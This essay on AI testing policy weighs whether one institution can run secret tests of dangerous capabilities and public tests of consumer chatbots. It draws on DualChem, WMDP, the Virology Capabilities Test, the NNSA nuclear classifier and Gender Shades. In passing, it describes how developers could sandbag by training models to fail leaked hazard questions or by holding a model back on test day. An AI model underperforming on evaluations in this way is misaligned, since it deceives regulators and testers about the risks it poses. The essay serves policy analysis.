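# Secret tests of dangerous AI capabilities and public tests of consumer AI: can one institution run both?

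## Two kinds of AI test and the institutions that run them

Governments and other bodies test artificial intelligence (AI) models for several purposes, two of which conflict. Security officials want to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, and they keep much of that work secret. Buyers and parents want to know how AI products treat ordinary users, and tests of this kind are most useful when the tester publishes the results and names the maker. The question is whether one institution can do both jobs and still have the public believe what it publishes, when the public knows it must also keep secrets.

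Suppose a government institute reports that a chatbot gives sound medical advice. Readers know that the institute withholds other results, perhaps on the same model, and that it may need the maker's goodwill to examine the next one. They may suspect selective disclosure, which means choosing which results to publish based on what they show. Outsiders cannot easily tell an honest institute from one that hides embarrassing findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", but a wholly secret test gives the public little except such faith to rely on.

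### What each kind of test involves

A hazardous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause mass harm, mainly through cyberattacks or through biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so examiners look for the most it could do for a determined wrongdoer. A consumer-facing evaluation tests how an AI product usually treats ordinary users who mean no harm, for example whether it is accurate, biased or safe for children.

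DualChem, a chemistry test that appeared in October 2026, is a harmless example of hazard testing. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems, developed it with the US government's AI testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), officials chose the subject of chemistry. Experts then put together 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that a chemist could use the answers for good or harm. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, gave the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein.

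Scale ran the questions on about 30 frontier models. The models answered correctly about half the time, and the best ones about 67% of the time. They often disagreed with the experts about how serious a question was, and they usually answered even the questions they rated as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern. The intended readers are government agencies. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that these agencies have to do the analysis and make the policy decisions.

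These tests are meant to estimate uplift, the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. Correct written answers are only indirect evidence of uplift, since no novice has to make anything in a laboratory. How to measure uplift well is still unsettled, and in late 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, was collecting public comments on a draft guide to measuring it.

In a typical public test of consumer AI, a consumer association might check how well five chatbots explain a shopper's right to a refund. Its staff buy subscriptions at the normal price, so the makers don't have to cooperate or even know about the test. A lawyer writes 200 questions with a correct answer to each. The staff put every question to every chatbot several times, each time in a new conversation, because a chatbot's answers can vary. Two markers who can't see which product wrote an answer grade it as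 right, wrong, or wrong in a way that would cost the shopper money. The association then publishes a table of results that names the five companies. Shoppers, journalists and rival firms read it, as do the makers, who learn what to fix. At worst, publication embarrasses a company, unfairly if the markers made mistakes.

Both testers would keep their questions secret. Fenkell explained that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without being any better at the subject. The refund test would become unreliable in the same way if its questions were widely distributed. NIST also withholds data for general performance testing. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. Secret questions are therefore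 normal in both kinds of work, and the conflict is mostly over what happens to the results.

### Six parts that a tester can disclose separately

A tester can decide separately whether each of six parts of a test should be secret or public.

- The fact that the test took place. In 2026 the American centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to the government-technology site MeriTalk. That told the public that the tests had happened without identifying the unreleased models.
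- The test items, which are the individual questions or tasks. Scale has described DualChem's subject matter and held back the questions.
- The elicitation method: the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A model with a web browser and fifty attempts may manage a task that the same model fails with neither. Without knowing the method, outsiders cannot tell a weak model from a half-hearted test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide for comment in early 2026, concedes that consistent practices for making evaluations transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".
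- The scores. In July 2026 the American and British institutes jointly published cyber results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes its success rate, with margins of error and other models for comparison, on a test of turning a known software flaw into a working attack.
- The pass threshold, meaning the score at which a tester or government treats a model as dangerous or, in the case of a product, as good enough. A government can classify the threshold itself, as the United States does for cyber capability under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which the law firm Cooley analysed in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).
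- The action taken. After a bad result a developer may delay a release, add a safeguard or do nothing. The British institute's website describes its work as supporting companies' "safety-related decisions", and a company can take such a decision without telling its customers that a test prompted it.

These parts are harder to separate in practice. A "pass" means little to someone who does not know the threshold. Disclosing one part can also reveal another. For example, if a company abruptly postpones a launch a week after a government test, people will guess at the score.

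### Classification, controlled data and trade secrets

Testers withhold results on three main legal grounds, and each protects a different interest.

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people with both a security clearance and a need to know. American officials mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage they would expect from its release. Only an official with the authority to declassify it can lift the restriction, so neither the developer of a model nor the scientist who tested it can do so.

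Controlled data is unclassified material whose sharing is restricted by law, contract or policy. An example is sensitive data on pathogens, which a biological test may well use. The US government calls its controlled data "controlled unclassified information", and NIST writes the security requirements for outside organisations that hold it on their computers. A university laboratory can therefore work on such a test without being a classified facility, but may be unable to post the test materials online.

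A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In AI testing, this could be a training method or the abilities of a model that the company has not announced. A US federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. But the company owns the secret and can agree to publication, so trade secrecy is the most negotiable of the three. It is also the one that gives the tested company a say in what the public learns.

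### The American institutions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It has no general power to regulate companies, which use its standards mostly by choice.

The government's AI testing centre is part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a 2023 Biden administration executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure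 from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes how that change affected another agency. Most of the centre's record is under the name CAISI.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists CAISI's duties. CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and checks adversaries' systems for backdoors and covert foreign influence. It helps industry write voluntary standards and argues abroad against regulation that the government considers burdensome. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super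 Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats these duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

CAISI's remit uses the word "unclassified", which places it closer to public testing than to secret testing, although it must also coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. None of its duties concerns the accuracy, bias or child safety of consumer products. The closest it comes to testing for buyers is an agreement, listed in NIST's news, to support evaluations when federal agencies procure AI.

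CAISI is connected to secret testing through TRAINS, the taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security. The US AI Safety Institute announced the taskforce on 20 November 2024 and became its chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories. Members jointly develop test methods, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which experts play the attacker. Their work covers areas including nuclear and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies.

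One of the founding participants was the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department. The NSA gathers intelligence from foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It knows a great deal about cyberattacks but publishes little of it. CAISI may also be moving closer to the security side of government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story from The Information, describes a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House science adviser and the National Cyber Director.

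### The British institute

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025. As of June 2026 it was a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its stated mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading systems before and after their release. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

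The institute's remit narrowed when its name changed. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers directed it towards chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The British institute, which publishes some of its findings and withholds others, has therefore been explicitly told to leave aside one of the standard subjects of consumer testing. Its American counterpart has no instruction to cover such subjects. Neither institute fully does both kinds of testing, but NIST as a whole comes closer because it houses both CAISI and the programme that grades models' general performance.

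### Access by consent

The association in the refund example could buy its chatbots as any customer would. Testing a model before its release, called pre-deployment testing, requires the developer's help, which both institutes get by agreement. CAISI's predecessor announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026, when CAISI also said that it had renegotiated the first two to suit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

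The British institute is in much the same position. It has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of such powers among ten gaps in British AI policy (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). In October the government had proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, warning that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it regulated alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier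 AI testing*, 2026).

Because of this dependence, a company that dislikes what an institute publishes can withdraw something the institute needs. A magazine that buys the toasters it tests at retail does not face that risk. The dependence does not prove that either institute is lenient.

### Tests that fit neither class

Some tests belong to both kinds. The clearest case is resistance to misuse, meaning how hard it is to get a model to do something its maker has tried to prevent. UK AISI studies this under the heading "Safeguards". Security agencies care because a weak safeguard could give a weapon-maker access to the model's full abilities, and parents care because the same weakness may let a teenager talk a chatbot into giving dangerous advice. DualChem also belongs to both kinds, since Scale measured models' knowledge of chemistry and whether they hold back answers that look risky.

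Crime is also hard to classify. Fraud harms consumers one at a time, and few people would call it mass harm like a chemical attack, yet the British government assigned it to its security institute. Tests for AI-made images of child sexual abuse concern child safety, which is clearly a consumer subject, but the test material can be illegal to possess, so no tester could publish it. CAISI's search for backdoors and covert influence in foreign models is national-security work, but the results also matter to anyone with such a model on their phone.

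Tests like these can be partly secret and partly public. An institute that found a way around a chatbot's safeguards could publish the maker's name and the failure rate but withhold the prompts that worked.

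## What hazardous-capability tests must keep secret, and why

Testing whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks produces true information that could itself help someone do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the usual term for this problem, "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

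Several of his types apply to AI testing. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or proof that something can be done, which may be enough for a capable person to work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public, because experts who announce which methods worry them most narrow the search for someone who wants to do harm. A test question with its answer may be a data hazard, and the choice of what to test may be an attention hazard.

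Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, since the benefits of the information may far outweigh the risk. He also warned that clumsy suppression can show an adversary that the hidden information is valuable, and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. "Secrecy breeds corruption," he wrote. A tester therefore needs a separate reason for each thing it withholds.

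### What outsiders could learn from each part of a test

Consider three readers of a leaked evaluation: an attacker who wants to cause mass harm, a rival state, and an AI developer.

Test items would help an attacker most if they came with answers, because experts have already picked out the difficult steps and written down how to get past them. Questions without answers would still show where experts think most people get stuck. A rival state with its own weapons scientists would learn less science from the items, but it would see what the government running the tests is worried about.

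If the test questions leak, a developer could use them to cheat. It may want a low score on a hazardous-capability test, unlike on an ordinary test, so it could train its model to fail or refuse the leaked questions and leave the rest of the model's dangerous knowledge in place.

Elicitation methods can be more dangerous than the test questions, because a good method gets a model to perform a dangerous task that the question only describes. The method may also work on other tasks and models. Lara Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, studied what the British and American institutes should share with similar bodies abroad. The resulting paper, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), warned that leaked elicitation methods could help people misuse existing or future models. A rival state could also use them to get more out of its own models.

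Testers with deep access to a model learn still more. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes outside evaluators who can retrain a model and examine its safety filters. These evaluators learn how to get past the filters. They may also be able to use the probabilities a model assigns to words to work out its size and design, which a competitor would like to know. Charnock and colleagues think that leaks are unlikely and that companies can limit the risk with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of who opened which file.

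An overall score is much less useful to an attacker. Knowing that a model answered 44% of a set of virology questions correctly doesn't teach anyone virology. But the score may help an attacker choose between models, and Thurnherr adds that leaked results could point malicious people or competitors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. The risk depends largely on how detailed the results are. If a tester reported that a model could help with one stage of an attack but was useless at the other four, an attacker would know where to use the model and where to recruit a person.

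Before a launch, competitors can learn from a score what a company is about to release. Thurnherr puts results shared before a model's release in the most restricted of three categories, and the same results shared afterwards in the middle one. The commercial reason for hiding a score is therefore weaker after release, but the security reason for hiding an elicitation method may be stronger, because attackers can then use the model.

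A pass threshold can reveal where a government doubts its own defences. If a government treats a model as dangerous once it can break into a certain kind of network undetected, anyone who reads the threshold learns that the government doubts its defenders would notice such a break-in. A developer could also use the threshold to work out how far to hold a model back on test day to stay below it.

Publishing a list of failures can be worse. Companies that make DNA to order check orders for dangerous sequences, and Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a test of whether a model can help someone evade that screening. The public can safely know that this test exists, but a list of the orders that got through would show criminals what the screeners cannot detect and would remain useful to them until every DNA company had fixed the gaps.

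The existence of a test and the action taken afterwards are usually the least sensitive parts, and developers hide them mostly for commercial reasons. Developers also mix commercial and security reasons. When Anthropic published a redacted version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it said the full version had more detail on proprietary matters, on information that could enable "threat actors", and on preliminary analyses. Only the second is about preventing attacks. Readers of such a document need to know which reason applies to each gap.

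### WMDP: a hazard test that anyone can read

One way around the secrecy problem is to write questions that are safe to publish. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *The WMDP Benchmark* because most tests of hazardous knowledge at the time were private, which kept outside researchers from studying the risk or ways to reduce it. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

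The questions test knowledge close to the dangerous kind, as a proxy for it. The writers first worked out how an attacker might use a model. They then asked about a precursor or single component of the hazardous knowledge, or about a less sensitive neighbouring topic. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. The team removed anything that a specialist flagged as sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Lawyers then helped check the set against American export controls. The work cost more than $200,000.

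The 2024 paper lists 4,157 questions, but later users count fewer. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget things, lists 3,668, of which 1,273 are in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

Li and colleagues checked whether their public questions were a useful proxy by comparing them with 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. They tested two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on both sets before and after "unlearning", a form of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. On the public biology questions, the models scored 65.5% and 76.3% before unlearning and about 30% afterwards, when guessing would give 25%. At each stage, each model's accuracy on the secret questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones.

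This is good evidence that a tester can sometimes learn what it needs without writing dangerous questions. But it comes from two small models and one subject, and the same team produced both sets. The design also has a weakness that secret tests avoid. Li and colleagues say a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one that scores well may still be unable to put the steps together. But a developer who has the questions can easily train a model to get them wrong, so publication does the most damage to low scores, which would otherwise be the most reassuring result.

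### The Virology Capabilities Test: secret questions and public scores

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers practical problems that virologists meet in the laboratory, such as working out why an experiment has gone wrong. Its designers made a different tradeoff, withholding the questions but publishing the scores.

The original paper described 322 questions, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer reports test results for its own model, gives the full set as 279. Of those, 172 require the model to interpret an image. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material.

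Götting and colleagues also gave the test to expert virologists, who answered questions matched to their specialisms and could use the internet. The experts averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models at the time, scored about 44% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered. It was important for governments to learn that a commercial chatbot could outperform most specialists at solving certain laboratory problems, and the scores showed this without revealing how to solve any of them.

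Without the comparison with experts, a score of 44% on questions that outsiders can't read would mean very little, since the questions might be trivial or impossible. The human baseline gives outsiders a sense of the difficulty without revealing the questions.

Readers still have to trust the designers on other points. The developer of Beam ran only the 107 questions without images and warned readers not to treat the result as a score on the full test. Without that warning, a reader might have compared the result with o3's 44% and drawn the wrong conclusion. The developer also noted that the test measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

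The same developer used a related test on human pathogens that biosecurity experts had selected for their potential as biological weapons. Both the questions and the choice of pathogens are sensitive. A ranked list of the pathogens experts fear most would be a clear example of Bostrom's attention hazard, even if every name on it were in a textbook.

### Nuclear testing and the Atomic Energy Act

The United States has a separate secrecy law for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called Restricted Data. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for officials who review documents, the category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material; and the use of that material to produce energy.

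Most classified information becomes secret when an official decides that it should be, but Restricted Data is secret from the start because of its subject, regardless of who produced it. Lawyers often call it "born secret". Under the statute, as printed by govinfo, officials release whatever they find can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

The Energy Department's regulations, published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal rules), make the rule narrower in practice. Officials reviewing new information must consider whether it is already widely known, whether it would help a terrorist or a foreign weapons programme, and whether the public would benefit from seeing it. They cannot classify it if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that private people produce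 without a government contract, and they must do so in writing and with a public notice. A chatbot's answer about weapon design would presumably be private information of this kind.

Even so, the regulations make it difficult to grade a model openly. Officials with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the accuracy of suspected nuclear secrets in published sources, because confirmation can do more damage than the original publication. Marking a chatbot's answer "correct" could have the same effect, because the model may have produced a dozen conflicting answers from public material and the mark would show which one was right. A company's own transcripts could therefore become far more sensitive once a government expert had marked them.

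Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the US nuclear arsenal, shows how a company can deal with this. In April 2024, NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and later its successor. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The company did not disclose what the testers found.

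In August 2025, Anthropic publicly described one result of the tests. After a year of testing, the NNSA had written a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote it at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic. The company's staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. They then had to check the classifier without showing the government their users' conversations or seeing the government's secrets, so they generated artificial conversations, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and had the NNSA confirm which ones deserved a warning.

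The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right, which implies that about three quarters of the test conversations were worrying. If there were about 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless, which is too few to rule out false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none of the 80. In real use, where nearly all conversations are harmless, that rate would produce far more false alarms than true ones. Anthropic did find false alarms after deploying the classifier, when events in the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly labelled those as ordinary talk about the news.

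So the public knows that the test took place, what Anthropic did next and how well the new safeguard performed, but not what Claude could do. Without that information, it is hard to assess an objection from Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear* summarises her view that the safeguard is "security theater", since a model that never had access to nuclear secrets cannot reveal them. The NNSA's secret findings would help to settle the point. The published accuracy figures don't answer her objection, because a filter can accurately flag questions that the model could not have answered anyway.

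Anthropic has been more open about its biological tests than its nuclear ones. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 describes the biological tests and explains that the company released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a weapon. Readers can therefore connect the tests to the decision, which they cannot do in the nuclear case.

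### Whether harmless facts can add up to a secret

The obvious objection to hiding scores is that an attacker learns almost nothing from a bare score. The scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, public since 2025, support this objection. Officials make the serious counterargument that someone can combine several harmless facts to work out a secret.

The nuclear regulations recognise two ways in which unclassified information can become sensitive when it is put together. In "association", two or more unclassified facts make a classified statement when combined in a particular way. In "compilation", a large number of similar unclassified items become sensitive because of how they were selected or arranged, or because the collection is so complete. An expert may need to add very little to reveal something sensitive. According to the Energy Department's booklet, if American experts analyse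 a foreign weapons programme, "a simple statement on the viability of the design" can be enough to reveal American technology.

An AI test could go wrong in the same way. An institute might announce that a model completed nine of ten tasks in a simulated attack on an industrial network. A procurement notice might show that the institute's simulator copies a particular water company's control system, and the model's developer might mention that a new safeguard will arrive next month. An attacker who combined these facts, each harmless enough by itself, would know which model to use, what to use it on and how long the opportunity will last.

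An American court considered this argument in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had taken everything from unclassified sources, but the government replied that the article still contained Restricted Data (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). The judge temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and replaced that order with a preliminary injunction on 26 March (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would damage press freedom, while wrongly allowing it might help spread a weapon that could kill everyone. The government dropped the case later that year, after other people had published similar material, and the magazine printed the article.

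Both sides can use this history. A determined outsider may be able to assemble something sensitive from public sources, but then others can too, so silencing the first may protect very little.

The argument from combination could also justify keeping almost any fact secret, since almost any fact could be the missing piece of something. An official who wants to hide an embarrassing result can therefore always appeal to it. The nuclear regulations provide some protection by forbidding officials to classify information to conceal a violation of the law or an administrative error, or to spare an organisation embarrassment. Officials should also put secret material in a separate addendum when they want to make as much as possible public. Such rules help little unless someone with a clearance can check how officials apply them.

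The reply is strongest against publishing detailed results, such as scores for each task, or long series of results that an attacker could compare. It is weak against publishing a single overall score for a model already on sale. An institute that withholds even that score should at least be able to tell a cleared reviewer which other facts would make it dangerous.

### Evidence from software vulnerabilities

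Most of this debate relies on hypothetical attackers. People in software security have argued for decades over a similar question, whether to announce software flaws, and economists have measured some of the effects.

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied how quickly software companies release patches, the updates that repair flaws. They found that disclosing a flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Companies therefore took longer to protect their customers when flaws were kept secret.

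Disclosure can also cause harm. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) compared the number of attacks on software flaws that were still secret, public but unpatched, or patched. On average, patched flaws attracted the most attacks. When a company released a patch for a previously secret flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined, probably because attackers study the patch to find the flaw and then attack customers who have not installed it.

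Some AI tests closely resemble this case. If a tester finds a way round a chatbot's safeguards, the company can usually repair the fault on its own servers, for every user at once. So the tester can keep the method secret for a fixed period, and the prospect of publication gives the company a reason to hurry. But the jump in attacks suggests that announcing the repair may lead attackers to try the same method on other companies' models.

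The comparison with software fails for knowledge about weapons. Nobody can patch a pathogen, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Publication then puts pressure on a company that may have no fix to offer, while the information stays useful to attackers for years. The software studies therefore support limiting how long fixable faults are kept secret, but they give no reason to publish instructions for harm that nobody can prevent.

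## How publishing results makes consumer-facing tests work, and where it fails

The case for secrecy is much weaker for consumer-facing tests, because hardly anyone could use a chatbot's score on refund law to hurt people. But publishing the score may also do no good, and a tester that depends on companies' cooperation needs some reason to think that naming them publicly changes anything.

Publishing results may lead buyers to choose a different product and companies to fix their faults once the public knows about them. It may also give regulators and courts evidence they would otherwise lack, and help outsiders find errors in the test. These effects depend on different information. Buyers need the product's name and score, while a company fixing a fault needs examples of the failures. People checking the test need its questions and method, which most buyers will ignore.

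### Whether buyers choose differently

Organisations seem to pay some attention to published results when they buy AI. NIST has tested face recognition software for many years and publishes the results with the developers' names. The American developer ROC (2025) used its results to promote itself as the leading American supplier for border checks and large investigative searches, presumably because it thought government customers would care. A NIST (2026) call for comments on a draft document listed procurement specialists among the people who use AI evaluation reports.

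Ordinary users may care much less. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, notes that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Someone who doesn't check the source of an answer is unlikely to look up the chatbot's test scores before asking. The evidence from other fields is mixed. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, cite a study in which public report cards for nursing homes made patients only minimally more likely to choose better homes. In another, school grades affected local house prices, but the effect faded.

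### Whether named companies fix their faults

The best evidence that naming companies works comes from tests of face analysis software. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their study, Gender Shades, used photographs of members of parliament, with many more women and darker-skinned people than most such tests. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

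On 19 December 2017, the researchers sent their paper to the three companies: Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++. That version did not name the companies, so they had time to respond before the public knew who they were. The names became public on 9 February 2018, when *The New York Times* covered the study. The procedure closely followed the one security researchers use to report software flaws.

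*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes a second round of testing on 21 August 2018. This round added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that Gender Shades had not named, for comparison. The gap in the table is the difference between a product's error rates on its worst and best groups. The four groups are darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

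| Product | Named in Gender Shades? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

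All three named companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190. Their products improved most on darker-skinned women, although IBM's still misclassified about 17% of them. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, did about as badly in 2018 as the named companies had a year earlier. Amazon's software misclassified 31% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

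We would expect this if naming companies led to the repairs, but the study's design can't fully prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start, as Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge. They also didn't choose the companies at random. They included Kairos because it had publicly engaged with Gender Shades, so it also knew about the problem and had its own reasons to act. Five companies are too few to average out such differences.

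The timing also makes it harder to tell what caused the improvement. IBM had improved results ready when the researchers published, so it had started fixing its system before the study publicly named it. The threat of publication may have been enough to prompt the fix.

Better scores on one task are also a poor guide to performance on others. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

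Companies can also learn from anonymous results. A NIST tester quoted by AFCEA, an association for defence technology professionals, said that seeing a rival do much better could inspire a developer by showing that better performance is possible. The developer needs only the rival's score for this, but customers, journalists and shareholders can pressure a company only if the results name it.

### Testing AI assistants on the news

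A more recent test covered products that far more people use. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, including the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), they put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact or added its own opinions.

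The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of the answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact. It also linked to a newspaper video that contained none of the information in its answer.

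The rate was 30% for Perplexity, 36% for ChatGPT, 37% for Copilot and 76% for Gemini, whose rate was high mostly because of poor sourcing. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%. The overall rate therefore didn't describe any of the four products well, and someone choosing between them needed the rate for each named product.

The BBC had published a similar test in February 2025, and the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds of BBC testing. This drop is weaker evidence for naming than the face analysis results, because developers update these products all the time and the BBC had no comparison group of assistants that it tested but did not name. The broadcasters were dissatisfied with the companies' response, and wrote that developers "have not prioritized this issue".

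The graders also had an interest in the outcome, because broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how the assistants use their work. A public institute would have a less obvious stake in the results, which is one argument for having it do this kind of testing. Telling the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reporting may also have produced more sourcing errors than an ordinary question would.

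The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025). In 2026, other organisations published their own tests, with less alarming results. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that no model repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

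The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). This test used different questions and scoring from the EBU's, so it can't show whether the assistants have improved since 2025.

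Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use it. An analysis by the charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave false information about online claims both before and after it published articles about those claims.

### Evidence for regulators and courts

Legislators and regulators can use a published result even if they took no part in the test. Kamala Harris, then a US senator, cited Gender Shades in letters to three federal agencies, including the FBI. Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to the police.

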